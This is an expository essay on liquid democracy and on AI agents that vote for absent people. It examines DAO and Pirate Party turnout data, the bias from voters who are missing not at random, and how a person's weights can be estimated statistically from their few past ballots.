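# How agents in liquid democracy can learn the preferences of people who rarely vote

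## Liquid democracy and agents that vote for absent people

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each person may vote directly or hand their vote to a delegate, and may take it back at any time. It combines direct democracy, in which everyone votes on every question, with representative democracy, in which people vote every few years for representatives who decide the questions for them. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2018) puts the practical limit of pure direct democracy at tens or at most hundreds of participants, because larger communities have more to decide but their members have no more time to spare. Liquid democracy lets people vote on the questions they care about and delegate the rest.

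Delegations can pass along a chain. Suppose Anna has no time to study a proposal and gives her vote to Ben. Ben trusts Clara's judgement more than his own, so he passes both votes to her. Clara then casts three votes: Anna's, Ben's and her own. A delegate's ballot thus counts for one plus the number of delegations received. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (Butterworth and Booth, 2023) uses this rule in its analysis. Votes can accumulate with one person this way. When the German Pirate Party tried liquid democracy for its internal decisions, one professor ended up with a large amount of voting power.

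Clara can't tell what Anna wants, because a delegation carries no instructions and Clara may never have met Anna, who chose Ben. Designers of these systems generally want delegates to vote in public, so that delegators (the people they represent) can check on them, and ordinary voters to vote in private, to guard against coercion and vote-buying. Information therefore flows mostly from delegates to delegators. Anna can withdraw her vote if she dislikes how Clara uses it, but Clara would learn little from that about what Anna would have preferred. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) makes a similar complaint about elected politicians, who receive coarse signals from voters and extrapolate the rest.

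This problem is worse when people delegate in advance, before they know anything about the issues that will come to a vote, and Butterworth and Booth argue that people set up most delegations this way. They estimate the share at roughly 90%, but they extrapolated it from Pirate Party statistics that do not separate advance delegations from fresh ones.

Knowing Anna's preferences matters little on some questions. Butterworth and Booth consider votes in which one of two options is objectively correct. Anna wants the correct option in such a vote, so she should pick a competent delegate. But whether a town should build a library or a playground depends on what its residents prefer, and a delegate who has never heard Anna's opinion on it can only vote their own.

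### The artificial delegate

An artificial delegate is a software agent that learns one person's preferences and votes for them when they are absent. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a restricted form of liquid democracy without chains of delegation. Each agent serves a single voter and has no vote of its own, so it cannot accumulate other people's votes.

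When Anna votes, her ballot counts as usual and her agent learns from it. When she is away, the agent casts the ballot it predicts she would have cast. Shah and colleagues work with approval ballots, on which voters mark every option they find acceptable. The agent uses a person's past approvals to estimate how much weight that person gives to features such as cost or feasibility, then applies those weights to the new options.

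This removes two of the standard worries about liquid democracy. Anna no longer has to find a person she trusts, which is hard when she knows little about the candidates, and no professor ends up with hundreds of votes. Whoever builds the software might hold a different kind of power, though, if everyone's agent leans the same way. The outcome also now depends heavily on how accurately the agents predict people's votes.

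### From augmented democracy to working platforms

In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a "digital twin", software that predicts how its user would vote on a bill before the legislature. The twin would draw on what users volunteer, including corrections when it guesses wrong, and on data they produce anyway, such as reading habits and purchases. Users would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time. Hidalgo dates his version of the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on January 11, 2018.

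Hidalgo wanted software because people lacked the time and attention to participate, which better communication technology would not fix. Online direct democracy already existed, but few people used it. Decide Madrid gave residents a say over about €30 million of public investment, yet only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. He meant his system as an unofficial, non-binding experiment, and he considered the software agents of the day too limited to make competent digital twins.

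*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice*, from the same year, was warier. It compared letting algorithms make political choices to a vice such as drug abuse, which a society might do better to regulate openly than to ban. It proposed publishing the algorithms' code and the number of people relying on it. A mild form of the practice already existed. In a 2012 survey, 20% to 40% of the electorate in several European countries had used websites that match a voter's answers to candidates.

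Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made new approaches feasible. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained six of them on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between policy proposals, and tested whether the models could predict other volunteers' choices. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes further and proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as their political delegate, as a way back to direct democracy. AI Frontiers describes an agent that votes when a person's record makes their position clear and otherwise asks them.

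*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) describes a public website where agents join discussions on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the answers, and uses it to write opinions and rank candidate statements. Users can inspect, edit or withdraw what the agent did in their name. The site had 159 agents at the time. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), has since extended digital twins from citizens to whole political parties.

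### Three ways to treat an absent voter

Every voting system has some rule for absent voters, if only a default one. Suppose Anna is away when the town chooses between the library and the playground. Ben wants the library and Clara wants the playground.

The oldest answer is that Anna consents to whatever the others decide. This assumes that she chose not to vote and that she did so because she was content. Shah and colleagues object that illness, emergencies and systemic barriers also keep people from voting. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* adds that a non-voter may dislike every option on offer. We can't tell these cases apart from the election result.

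A system can instead record an empty ballot for Anna, one that approves of nothing. In a single vote this has the same effect as consent, because Anna adds nothing to either side and Ben and Clara tie. But the system now records that she lost, whereas under the consent reading it records that she is satisfied with the result. That matters under voting rules that compensate people for past defeats, because Anna builds up credit for losses she may never have felt. Shah and colleagues warn that such voters can return with more influence than people who turned up every time. Taken literally, an empty ballot also assumes that Anna would have rejected every option, which is implausible for most absent voters. Its advantage is that nobody has to guess what she wants. It does little harm to the result if the absent voters would have split much as the others did, and more if they would have split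 differently.

With a predicted ballot, Anna's agent estimates that she would have chosen the library, and the library wins by two votes to one. This treatment assumes that her preferences are stable enough to infer from her past ballots. Shah and colleagues assume stable preferences in their model but acknowledge that real preferences shift with new information and discussion. The treatment also assumes that she wants to take part. If someone abstains in protest, the agent casts a ballot she declined to cast, and it cannot detect the protest from her past approvals alone. This seems a serious drawback, and probably a reason to let people switch their agent off for a given vote. The prediction also has the most influence when the voters who are present are closely divided, so a wrong prediction does the most damage in those votes.

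### Two standards of success

There are two ways to judge predicted ballots. Individual accuracy is how often a predicted ballot matches the one the person would have cast. Outcome agreement is how often a vote with predicted ballots has the same winner as it would if everyone voted in person. High accuracy does not guarantee high agreement, as an example with three voters shows. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara all miss a yes-or-no vote, and compare two sets of agents that could vote for them.

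| | Anna | Ben | Clara | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots they would have cast | yes | yes | no | yes |
| First set of agents | yes | no | no | no |
| Second set of agents | yes | no | yes | yes |

The first set has two of the three ballots right but elects the wrong option. The second has only one right but elects the correct option, because its mistakes about Ben and Clara cancel out. If every vote went this way, the first set would score 67% on individual accuracy and 0% on outcome agreement, while the second would score 33% and 100%. The gap can be wider in larger electorates. With 101 voters split 51 to 50, one wrong ballot on the majority side reverses the result even though 99% of the ballots are right.

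*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) draws a related distinction for agents that write opinions instead of marking ballots. It studies groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom looking for a consensus statement on a political question. A "digital clone" behaves exactly as the person would in every situation, while a digital representative only has to bring the group to an equivalent outcome. Jarrett and colleagues find cloning too strict as a test because two people can word the same point differently without affecting the decision, and too lax because small mismatches can compound over several rounds of discussion. Their own measure is the largest gap, across the decision procedures considered, between the payoffs participants can expect with the real people and with the agents. Perfect cloning is sufficient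 to pass this test but not necessary.

Some studies of artificial delegates measure how well a model predicts individual choices and others measure how well it reproduces collective results, so their headline results need careful reading. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis reports both. The best model predicted about 77% of individual choices between pairs of proposals. The thesis also tests how well a small sample of participants, supplemented with model predictions, reproduces each proposal's popularity in the whole group. For a 5% sample, the predictions raised the fit (R², where 100% is perfect) from about 30% to about 75%. *Generative AI voting* (2026) claims that fair collective choice is resilient to the biases and inconsistencies of language models, which could be true even if many individual ballots are wrong.

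Shah and colleagues use a measure they call overlap, which counts a round as a success if the result with agents matches either the result under full turnout or the result among those who actually voted. This is looser than outcome agreement. An agent that always cast an empty ballot would score a perfect overlap because it would never change the result among those who voted. A high overlap is therefore better evidence that agents do little damage than that they represent absent voters.

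Which standard should count for more depends on who is judging the agents. A town council that wants the decision its residents would have made can accept errors that cancel out. But Clara's agent voted yes when she would have voted no, so she has a fair complaint even though the overall result was right.

### The people with the least on record

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give a simple model of what happens when an agent knows little. They describe a person's preference as a single number, θ. The agent starts from a prior, μ, which is what it assumes about a person before it has seen any of that person's choices. If the person reveals a share α of their preferences, the agent's estimate is on average

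λ(α) · θ + (1 − λ(α)) · μ

where the weight λ rises from 0, when the person reveals nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. Put Anna at 80 on a scale of 100 and the prior at 50. With a weight of 0.9 the agent places her at 77. With a weight of 0.1 it places her at 53, and she has in effect the average person's representative.

Revealing preferences takes effort in this model, so people whose views lie close to the prior rationally say nothing, since the agent's estimate of them is already about right. Their thin records are no great worry. But when communicating takes more effort, people whose views lie further from the prior also stay silent. Chen and colleagues assume for simplicity that communicating takes everyone the same effort. In reality, a person with unusual views and no free time may leave the same blank record as a person with average views, and the agent cannot tell them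 apart.

In HABERMOLT, Low and colleagues compared opinions that agents wrote from general memory with opinions written after an interview on the topic. The opinions from memory were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that these opinions reflected the language model's default view rather than the user's. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the evidence is limited. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive, which suggests that an agent needs relevant information rather than just more information.

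An agent that learns from ballots faces a simpler version of the same difficulty, because the people who most need an artificial delegate give it the least to learn from. Over fifty votes, a person who takes part one time in ten needs a delegate 45 times but leaves only five ballots, compared with 45 ballots from a person who takes part nine times in ten. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, agents ran short of feedback as the absence rate, the chance that a given voter misses a given vote, approached one.

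## How few people vote and how they differ from those who do not

Absence rates close to 100% are common where people have used delegated voting at scale. Most of the evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that run software or a shared fund by vote. Members hold tradable tokens and usually get one vote per token, so most DAO statistics count tokens instead of people.

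Hall and Miyazaki, in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative* (2024), analysed 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders had delegated 17% of voting tokens. *What happens when anyone can be your representative*, Hall's shorter account of the same data for an investment firm that Hall advises, reports that delegates took part in only about 33% of votes. If all delegates were equally active, they would cast about 6% of all voting tokens in a typical vote. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the more active delegates attracted more tokens. Hall (2025), in *Liquid Democracy*, reports that websites for finding a delegate raised delegation modestly, by roughly 25%.

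### Turnout, delegation and ballots per person

Turnout is the share of possible votes that people or their delegates cast on a proposal. The delegated share is the share of those possible votes that people have handed to someone else, whether or not that person votes. An artificial delegate learns from the ballots one person has cast over time, and we can't work out how many there are from turnout or delegation figures.

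Whether people have a delegate is a poor guide to whether they will vote. In LiquidFeedback, the software that the German Pirate Party used, people often name a delegate as a backup, and the system suspends the delegation whenever they vote themselves. Grossi and Nitsche (2025), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, point out that having a delegate does not signal an intention to abstain, and that people without one may also abstain.

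*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent turnout figures, from 54 DAOs examined on 5 October 2026. For each DAO, it divided the average number of votes cast on up to 20 recent proposals by the total token supply. The median was 4.3% and the mean 9.4%. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found 1% to 2% of eligible voters taking part and another that found an average of 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary corporations.

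Turnout is low partly because it is measured as a share of all tokens, including those in a DAO's treasury, which nobody is supposed to vote with, and founders' tokens, which may be locked for years. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs and found that in the median DAO only about 79% of the supply was outside such accounts. Most of these DAOs also require holders to register tokens before voting, and in those that do, holders had registered an average of only 21% of the remaining tokens. By these percentages, a turnout of 4.3% of all tokens is about 5.5% of the tokens in members' hands and roughly a quarter of the registered ones, though this conversion is rough because the two samples differ. It still suggests that many absent token holders never got as far as deciding whether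 to vote on a given proposal.

High turnout can be misleading too. *Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025) found that about 64% of voting power took part in 14 DAOs on another blockchain, the Internet Computer. Members there earn rewards for voting, and they can set their accounts to vote automatically with the majority of a group they follow. A member can therefore be recorded as voting on every proposal without reading any of them. The absence rate, which counts only ballots that people cast themselves, could be very high in such a system, and an agent that learned from the automatic ballots would learn about the people its owner follows.

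In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed the Pirate Party's LiquidFeedback records from August 2010 to November 2013. The system's 13,836 registered users could vote on 6,517 initiatives. The median voter cast eight votes, while 54 members cast more than a thousand each.

For DAOs, the counts in *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) allow a rough estimate. The table divides the votes recorded on the blockchain up to June 2025 by the number of addresses in each delegation network.

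| DAO | Proposals made | Votes recorded | Addresses | Votes per address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 794 | 24,877 | 1,112 | 22 |
| Compound | 393 | 16,812 | 15,230 | 1.1 |
| Uniswap | 87 | 55,776 | 49,926 | 1.1 |
| ENS | 42 | 6,644 | 115,600 | 0.06 |

A few very active voters pull these averages up, so the typical address in the bottom three probably never voted on the blockchain. One person may also own several addresses. The counts leave out votes on Snapshot, a website where many DAOs vote more cheaply. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) reports that Snapshot collected about 58 million votes between October 2020 and November 2023. Most forum users also write little. Messias and Ide collected posts from 14 DAO discussion forums, and in 13 of them the median user had posted once or twice.

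People who delegate have longer voting records than most. Pirate Party members who had delegated at least once had a median of 42 votes, compared with an overall median of eight. Hall also found that DAO members who had voted often were more likely to delegate. An artificial delegate would therefore have an easier task if it were tested on people who already delegate than if it were tested on people who rarely vote.

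### Where delegated votes go

A few delegates hold most of the delegated votes. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the largest delegate held 42% of delegated voting power and the ten largest held 98%. Many DAOs have a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a result to count. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where this could be calculated, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, though not necessarily pass a proposal. Messias and Ide found that one delegate controlled half of the delegated power in ENS. Concentration may be increasing. DL News described a report on six large DAOs in which median voter participation fell in five during 2025, while the number of votes cast rose in all six.

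Delegation only partly explains why voting power is concentrated, since token ownership is already very unequal. Pahari and colleagues compared the ten most powerful delegates with the ten most powerful direct voters and found a negligible difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation. Hall adds that even the largest delegates usually hold a small fraction of the tokens in circulation. Their share of the votes cast is large mainly because so many other tokens are not voted.

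A model by Grossi and Nitsche shows how the number of votes that reach a delegate depends on how often people are absent. Suppose each person votes in person with probability one half, and otherwise passes on their own vote and any they have received. A vote that starts d steps away from a delegate reaches that delegate only if all d people along the way are absent, which has probability 0.5 to the power d. A delegate who votes at the end of a chain of 10,000 people can therefore expect to cast only about two votes, including their own. Turnout in most DAOs is far below 50%, so more votes would get through. With an absence rate of a, the expected total at the end of a very long chain is 1/(1 − a), which is 20 votes at 95% absence and 100 at 99%. If 10,000 people instead delegate directly to one person who votes, that person can expect to cast about 9,500 votes at 95% absence.

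When a few delegates hold many of the votes, the absence of one can also leave many votes uncounted. In simulations in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026), up to 49% of all votes were lost when the most popular delegates failed, if delegations were public and each voter had named only one delegate. Letting voters rank several delegates and leave a fallback ballot of their own kept the loss to about 3%.

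It is less clear how often concentrated power changes the result. When Kling and colleagues recalculated the Pirate Party's votes without any delegations, about 85% of the outcomes stayed the same. Members with many delegations tended to vote with the majority, but they did not necessarily vote as their delegators wished. Before a delegation began, the future delegate and delegator had agreed on 61% of the initiatives on which both voted, compared with 51% for random pairs of voters. An artificial delegate should easily exceed 61% agreement, at least for people with a reasonable number of recorded ballots.

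### Why people stay away

Some token holders can't vote even if they want to. Pahari and colleagues estimate that more than 10% of the tokens outside treasuries and locked accounts sit on centralised exchanges, which hold them for customers and generally don't vote. Other holders lend their tokens to earn a return and give up the vote by doing so. Keeping tokens on an exchange or lending them doesn't tell us much about a holder's view of a particular proposal, although someone who treats tokens purely as an investment may well want different things from someone who uses the software.

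Of the people who don't vote, those who lack time are the easiest for an agent to represent. They have preferences and would express them if voting took no effort, so their older ballots are a sensible guide to the missing ones. People who don't vote because they lack information are harder to represent, because they may not have a preference yet. Hall notes that many Californians skip some questions on a long ballot or answer them more or less at random. An agent for such a person has to predict either how they would have voted without thinking or how they would have voted after studying the question, and these may be quite different. Past ballots are evidence of how they would vote after study only if they cast those ballots with some care.

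Some contented people don't vote because they expect to like the result. The lopsided results of DAO votes offer some support for this. In the DAOs that Okutan and colleagues studied, an average of 96.8% of the participating voting power approved a proposal. If the absent members mostly agreed, filling in their ballots would only widen the margin. But the results would look equally lopsided if opponents had given up on voting. When one delegate can meet the quorum alone, a small holder may reasonably decide that voting is pointless. Distrust of this kind suggests that the missing preferences differ from the recorded ones, and that the person's voting record may stop around the time they became unhappy.

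Deliberate protest is different because the person abstains to express a view. When a proposal needs a quorum, abstaining can be the most effective way to oppose it. An agent that voted no on the person's behalf could help the proposal reach its quorum and pass.

All these cases usually look the same in an agent's data, which show only a missing vote. Researchers can ask people for their reasons, or build separate profiles of likely abstainers, as they have for a local vote in the Swiss city of Aarau. If a person doesn't correct their agent's ballot, they may agree with it or may never have looked at it.

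### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians ask whether the absence of an answer depends on the answer itself. Data are missing at random when, among people who look alike in everything the agent knows, voters and non-voters have the same distribution of preferences. Turnout can still differ greatly between groups, so the name is a little misleading. Data are missing not at random when the preferences of voters and non-voters differ even among people who look alike in this way.

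Suppose a town of 1,000 people is voting on whether to build a library or a playground. Half of them are parents of young children. The playground is the choice of 80% of parents and 30% of the others, which makes 55% overall. Parents are busy, so only 10% of them vote, compared with 50% of everyone else. Of the 50 parents who vote, 40 choose the playground, as do 75 of the 250 other voters. The playground loses with 115 of 300 votes, or 38%.

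If parents who vote want the same things as parents who don't, the data are missing at random given parenthood, and the town can recover the true 55% by giving each group its proper weight, half of the total. Li and Pournaras report that education predicts turnout in Switzerland, where an average of 47% of voters took part between 2011 and 2024. The system can correct for that difference in the same way if it knows people's education levels and education accounts for the whole link between opinion and turnout.

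Now suppose that the parents who want the playground are the busiest, and only 5% of them vote, compared with 30% of the parents who want the library. Fifty parents still vote, so turnout in each group is the same as before, but only 20 of the 50 choose the playground. Reweighting the groups now gives 35% support for the playground, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected result in the first case. The town could not tell from the turnout figures or the ballots that its correction had failed. It would need information from outside the vote, such as a survey that reached the absent parents.

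### Which people vote, and on which issues

The example is about which people vote, and this matters most to someone estimating what a whole town wants. An agent that serves only Anna has to consider how she chooses the questions she votes on.

The Pirate Party data suggest that such selective voting is common. Kling and colleagues found 160 fairly active members who had only ever voted yes. These members may have voted only for initiatives they supported and hoped that the rest would miss the quorum. If so, an agent that took their ballots at face value would conclude that they approve of everything and vote for the proposals they hoped would fail. Treating every skipped vote as a no would also be a mistake, because a member may have skipped it while on holiday.

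Members approved about 80% of initiatives in their earliest votes, but the share fell below 50% among those with long experience. Kling and colleagues saw this decline among both frequent and occasional voters and attribute it to members growing more critical. It could also come partly from people starting with the issues that attracted them to the party. Either way, a typical member's eight ballots come from the period when members approve the most, so an agent that extrapolated from them would probably approve too many initiatives.

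Effort also affects which issues people vote on. Okutan and colleagues found lower participation on critical proposals, such as spending from the treasury, than on most others. They think this is because members have to set up automatic following separately for such proposals. A member's voting record may therefore be sparsest on the highest-stakes decisions, for reasons that have little to do with how much they care.

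### How far low turnout can distort a result

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, gave an exact formula for the error that comes from hearing only some of the people, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Applied to voting, it reads

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here the error is the average opinion of voters minus the average opinion of everyone. Turnout is f, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people disagree. The correlation ρ measures how closely voting is related to opinion across the whole population, and is zero if supporters and opponents of a proposal are equally likely to vote.

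The formula follows from giving each person a number, 1 if they vote and 0 if they don't. The gap between the voters' average opinion and the overall average equals the covariance between this number and opinion, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between the two times their standard deviations, and the number's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)) because it equals 1 with frequency f. Dividing this by f gives the square root in the formula. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any electorate, whatever people's reasons for not voting.

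For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, σ is 0.5. The table shows the effect of a small correlation of 0.05 at different levels of turnout.

| Turnout | Error | Turnout among supporters | Turnout among opponents | Random sample that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 52.5% | 47.5% | 400 people |
| 5% | 11 points | 6.1% | 3.9% | 21 people |
| 1% | 25 points | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4 people |

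At 1% turnout, an evenly divided electorate would appear to support the proposal by three to one. The last column gives the size of a random sample with the same typical error, f/((1 − f)ρ²). This size does not depend on the size of the electorate, so at this correlation, a 1% turnout in a country of millions would be no more informative than asking four people at random. Meng applied this analysis to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between answering a survey and supporting Donald Trump, and calculated that answers from 2.3 million people were about as informative as a random sample of 400.

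The table makes the strong assumption that the correlation stays fixed as turnout falls. Under that assumption, supporters are about 1.1 times as likely to vote as opponents at 50% turnout but three times as likely at 1%. If the ratio stayed at 1.1, the error would stay at 2.5 points however low turnout fell, and the correlation would shrink to about 0.005 at 1%. The ratio should stay the same if busy people on both sides stop voting in equal proportion. It seems more likely to grow if the last people still voting are those with the most to gain, such as a proposal's authors or the recipients of its money. We can't tell which happens from DAO records alone, because they don't contain the opinions of people who never voted.

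### Estimating what non-voters would have chosen

Political scientists have long tried to estimate how elections would have gone with full turnout. In *The Partisan Effects of Low Turnout* (2007), Patrick Bernhagen and Michael Marsh treated abstention as a missing-data problem. They used post-election surveys, in which non-voters also answered questions about themselves and their political views. With a method called multiple imputation, they used the relationship between such answers and party choice among voters to fill in a choice for each non-voter several times, with random variation. The spread between the completed versions shows how uncertain the guesses are. Most estimated changes in parties' vote shares were small, though smaller parties and parties outside government tended to gain.

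Jack Citrin, Eric Schickler and John Sides reached a similar conclusion about US Senate elections in *What If Everyone Voted?* (2003). Non-voters leaned somewhat more towards the Democrats than voters did, but few races would have had a different winner if everyone had voted.

Both studies had to assume that non-voters would have chosen like voters who gave the same survey answers. They also had to assume that the non-voters who agreed to a survey resembled those who refused, which is doubtful if distrust keeps people from both voting and answering surveys. The parties would presumably also have campaigned differently if they had expected everyone to vote.

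Studying a real increase in turnout avoids some of these assumptions. *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013) compares Australian states, which made voting compulsory at different times in the early twentieth century. Turnout rose by about 24 percentage points, and the Labor Party's share of the vote rose by 7 to 10 points, a much bigger shift than imputation usually predicts. The comparison is imperfect because Australia then had sharper class divisions than most of the countries in the imputation studies. Still, the result is a reason not to treat small imputed effects as proof that low turnout does little harm.

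More recent work, including *Generative AI voting*, replaces the survey model with language models that simulate abstaining voters. This needs fewer survey answers per person, but it assumes that the language model can predict how people with given traits would vote, including those who abstain. Li and Pournaras warn that when many voters rely on the same model, a single bias affects all their ballots. Such errors do not cancel out the way independent errors tend to.

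Imputation also drew on more data about each non-voter than most artificial delegates would have. Non-voters in a post-election survey have typically told the interviewer their age, education and opinion of the main parties, while a token holder who has never voted may be known only by a wallet address and a balance.

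## Estimating one voter's preferences from past ballots

An artificial delegate needs a model of how Anna chooses before it can learn from her ballots. The usual one is a random utility model, in which each option has a partly random score and people prefer options with higher scores. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) shows how to fit a broad class of these models efficiently. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a system that fits a separate model to each voter's choices between pairs of options.

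### From weights to a ballot

Shah and colleagues describe each option by its scores, from 0 to 1, on features such as cost-effectiveness and feasibility. Anna has a weight for each feature. No weight is negative and the weights sum to one, so each is that feature's share of her concern. An option's utility, meaning how much she values it, is the weighted sum of its scores:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

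Suppose Anna gives cost-effectiveness a weight of 0.6 and feasibility a weight of 0.4. A cycle path that scores 0.5 on cost-effectiveness and 0.9 on feasibility has a utility of 0.66 for her, and a fountain that scores 0.7 and 0.2 has a utility of 0.50. If her approval threshold τ is 0.6, she approves only the cycle path.

People aren't this consistent, so the model adds random noise, ε, and Anna approves an option when u + ε > τ. The noise represents misreadings, doubts and small shifts in what she cares about. In Shah and colleagues' formulation, the noise takes one value per ballot, so a generous mood would raise u + ε for every option on it. But their estimator treats the options on a ballot as independent evidence, which overstates how much one ballot reveals.

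### From ballots back to weights

The agent has to run this model in reverse. It assumes that Anna approves an option with probability

p = σ(u − τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for an option exactly at the threshold and more for options above it. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weights and threshold under which Anna's actual ballots would have been most probable. In practice it maximises the logarithm of that probability:

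ℓ = Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The sum runs over every option on every ballot Anna has cast, and y is 1 if she approved the option and 0 if she didn't. If the model predicted a 90% chance that she would approve an option and she did, the option adds log 0.9, or about −0.1. If she rejected it, the option adds log 0.1, or about −2.3, so confident mistakes lower the sum the most.

A program can start from equal weights and improve them in small steps. At each step, for each feature, it multiplies every option's y − p by the option's score on that feature and adds up the results. A positive total means that Anna approved options with high scores on that feature more often than the current weights predict, so the program raises the feature's weight. It then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they still sum to one, updates the threshold in a similar way, and repeats until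 the log-likelihood stops improving. The log-likelihood is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. When Anna is absent, her agent approves every option whose estimated utility reaches the estimated threshold.

Shah and colleagues' formula omits s, the scale of the noise. A model needs to divide u − τ by s to describe both careful and erratic voters, and leaving it out amounts to fixing s at 1. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so with a threshold of 0.5, even a perfect option would have only a 62% chance of approval, and a worthless one would have 38%. An agent that used this formula for a consistent voter would tend to put too much weight on the feature that matters most to that voter, because it has no other way to move its predictions closer to 0% or 100%.

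### What two choices reveal

An example with two features and no noise shows how ballots narrow down the weights. Anna puts weight w on cost-effectiveness and 1 − w on feasibility.

A voter gives weight w to an option's first score and 1 − w to its second. She once preferred a park with scores (0.4, 0.8) to a car park with scores (0.9, 0.2). The park's utility is 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w), or 0.8 − 0.4w, and the car park's is 0.2 + 0.7w. Her choice means that 0.8 − 0.4w > 0.2 + 0.7w, so w is below 0.545. Later she preferred a clinic with scores (0.8, 0.1) to a theatre with scores (0.2, 0.3), so 0.1 + 0.7w > 0.3 − 0.1w and w is above 0.25.

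Now Anna is away, and the choice is between a library with scores (0.7, 0.3) and a playground with scores (0.3, 0.6). She would prefer the library if 0.3 + 0.4w > 0.6 − 0.3w, or w is above about 0.43. Weights of 0.3 and 0.5 both fit all her past choices but lead to opposite ballots.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes the same picture for any number of features. The weights that fit the voter's record so far form a region called the version space, which starts as a triangle when there are three features. A new choice teaches the agent something only if it rules out some of these weights, which cuts a piece off the region.

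Approval ballots contain comparisons of this kind. If Anna's threshold is steady, she values each option she approves more than each one she doesn't. A ballot with two approvals among five options gives six comparisons, and a ballot with every option approved gives none.

The estimate also depends on how much noise the agent assumes in Anna's choices. In the logistic model for pairs, she chooses option A over option B with probability σ((u_A − u_B)/s), where s is the noise scale. If the agent assumes s = 0.1, her two past choices give an estimate for w of 0.40, well inside the range. If it assumes s = 1, the estimate falls to 0.11, and the agent would wrongly predict her choice on the clinic, even though that was one of the two choices it learned from.

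### Ballots against parameters

With five features, the agent has to estimate the threshold and four weights, since the fifth weight follows from the others. Shah and colleagues simulate 50 votes with five options each. The table shows how much data the agent would have from voters with different absence rates.

| Absence rate | Expected ballots | Approve-or-reject answers | Chance of no ballot at all | Share of missed votes that come before the first ballot |
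|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 125 | almost 0% | 4% |
| 90% | 5 | 25 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 98% | 1 | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 61% | 79% |

The chance that a voter never casts a ballot is the absence rate raised to the power 50. The last column matters because the agent has to vote from the start, before it has the full record. At 90% absence, nearly every voter takes part at some point, but agents still cast a fifth of their ballots with no data. At 98% absence, they cast almost two thirds with no data.

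A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have ten "events" per feature, where an event is an instance of the rarer answer. A voter who approves two options in five needs 25 ballots per feature to meet it, which is the number in the table at 50% absence. At 90% absence, there are only two events per feature. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, consider the evidence for the rule weak. Of three earlier simulation studies, one supported it, one found severe problems mainly between two and four events per feature, and one found substantial problems even above ten. Two events per feature is low by the standards of all three studies.

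Researchers who fit models to individual people usually collect much more data per person than a rare voter's past ballots provide. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses one dataset in which 19 people involved in a food charity each made 45 choices between pairs of recipients described by seven features. In another, on who should receive a donated kidney, each person made about 400 choices between patients described by five features. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) fit a separate logistic regression to each person in four datasets of this kind, with four to eight features. For a 24-feature dataset on self-driving cars, they instead fit one model per country and leave out countries with fewer than 1,000 responses.

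Real ballots often carry less information than the simulated ones. A yes-or-no vote on one proposal gives one answer instead of five, so the median Pirate Party member, with eight votes, gave eight answers. A person who is absent 90% of the time would need about 450 proposals to give 45 answers.

### How fast the error falls

Under the logistic model, Ge and colleagues give a bound on the error in the weights of the form

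error ≤ C · √((m + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here m is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and C is a constant. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the options vary enough on every feature. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The bound is about 2.2 times as large with five ballots as with 25, and five times as large with one. Since every weight lies between 0 and 1, a bound that large may not rule anything out.

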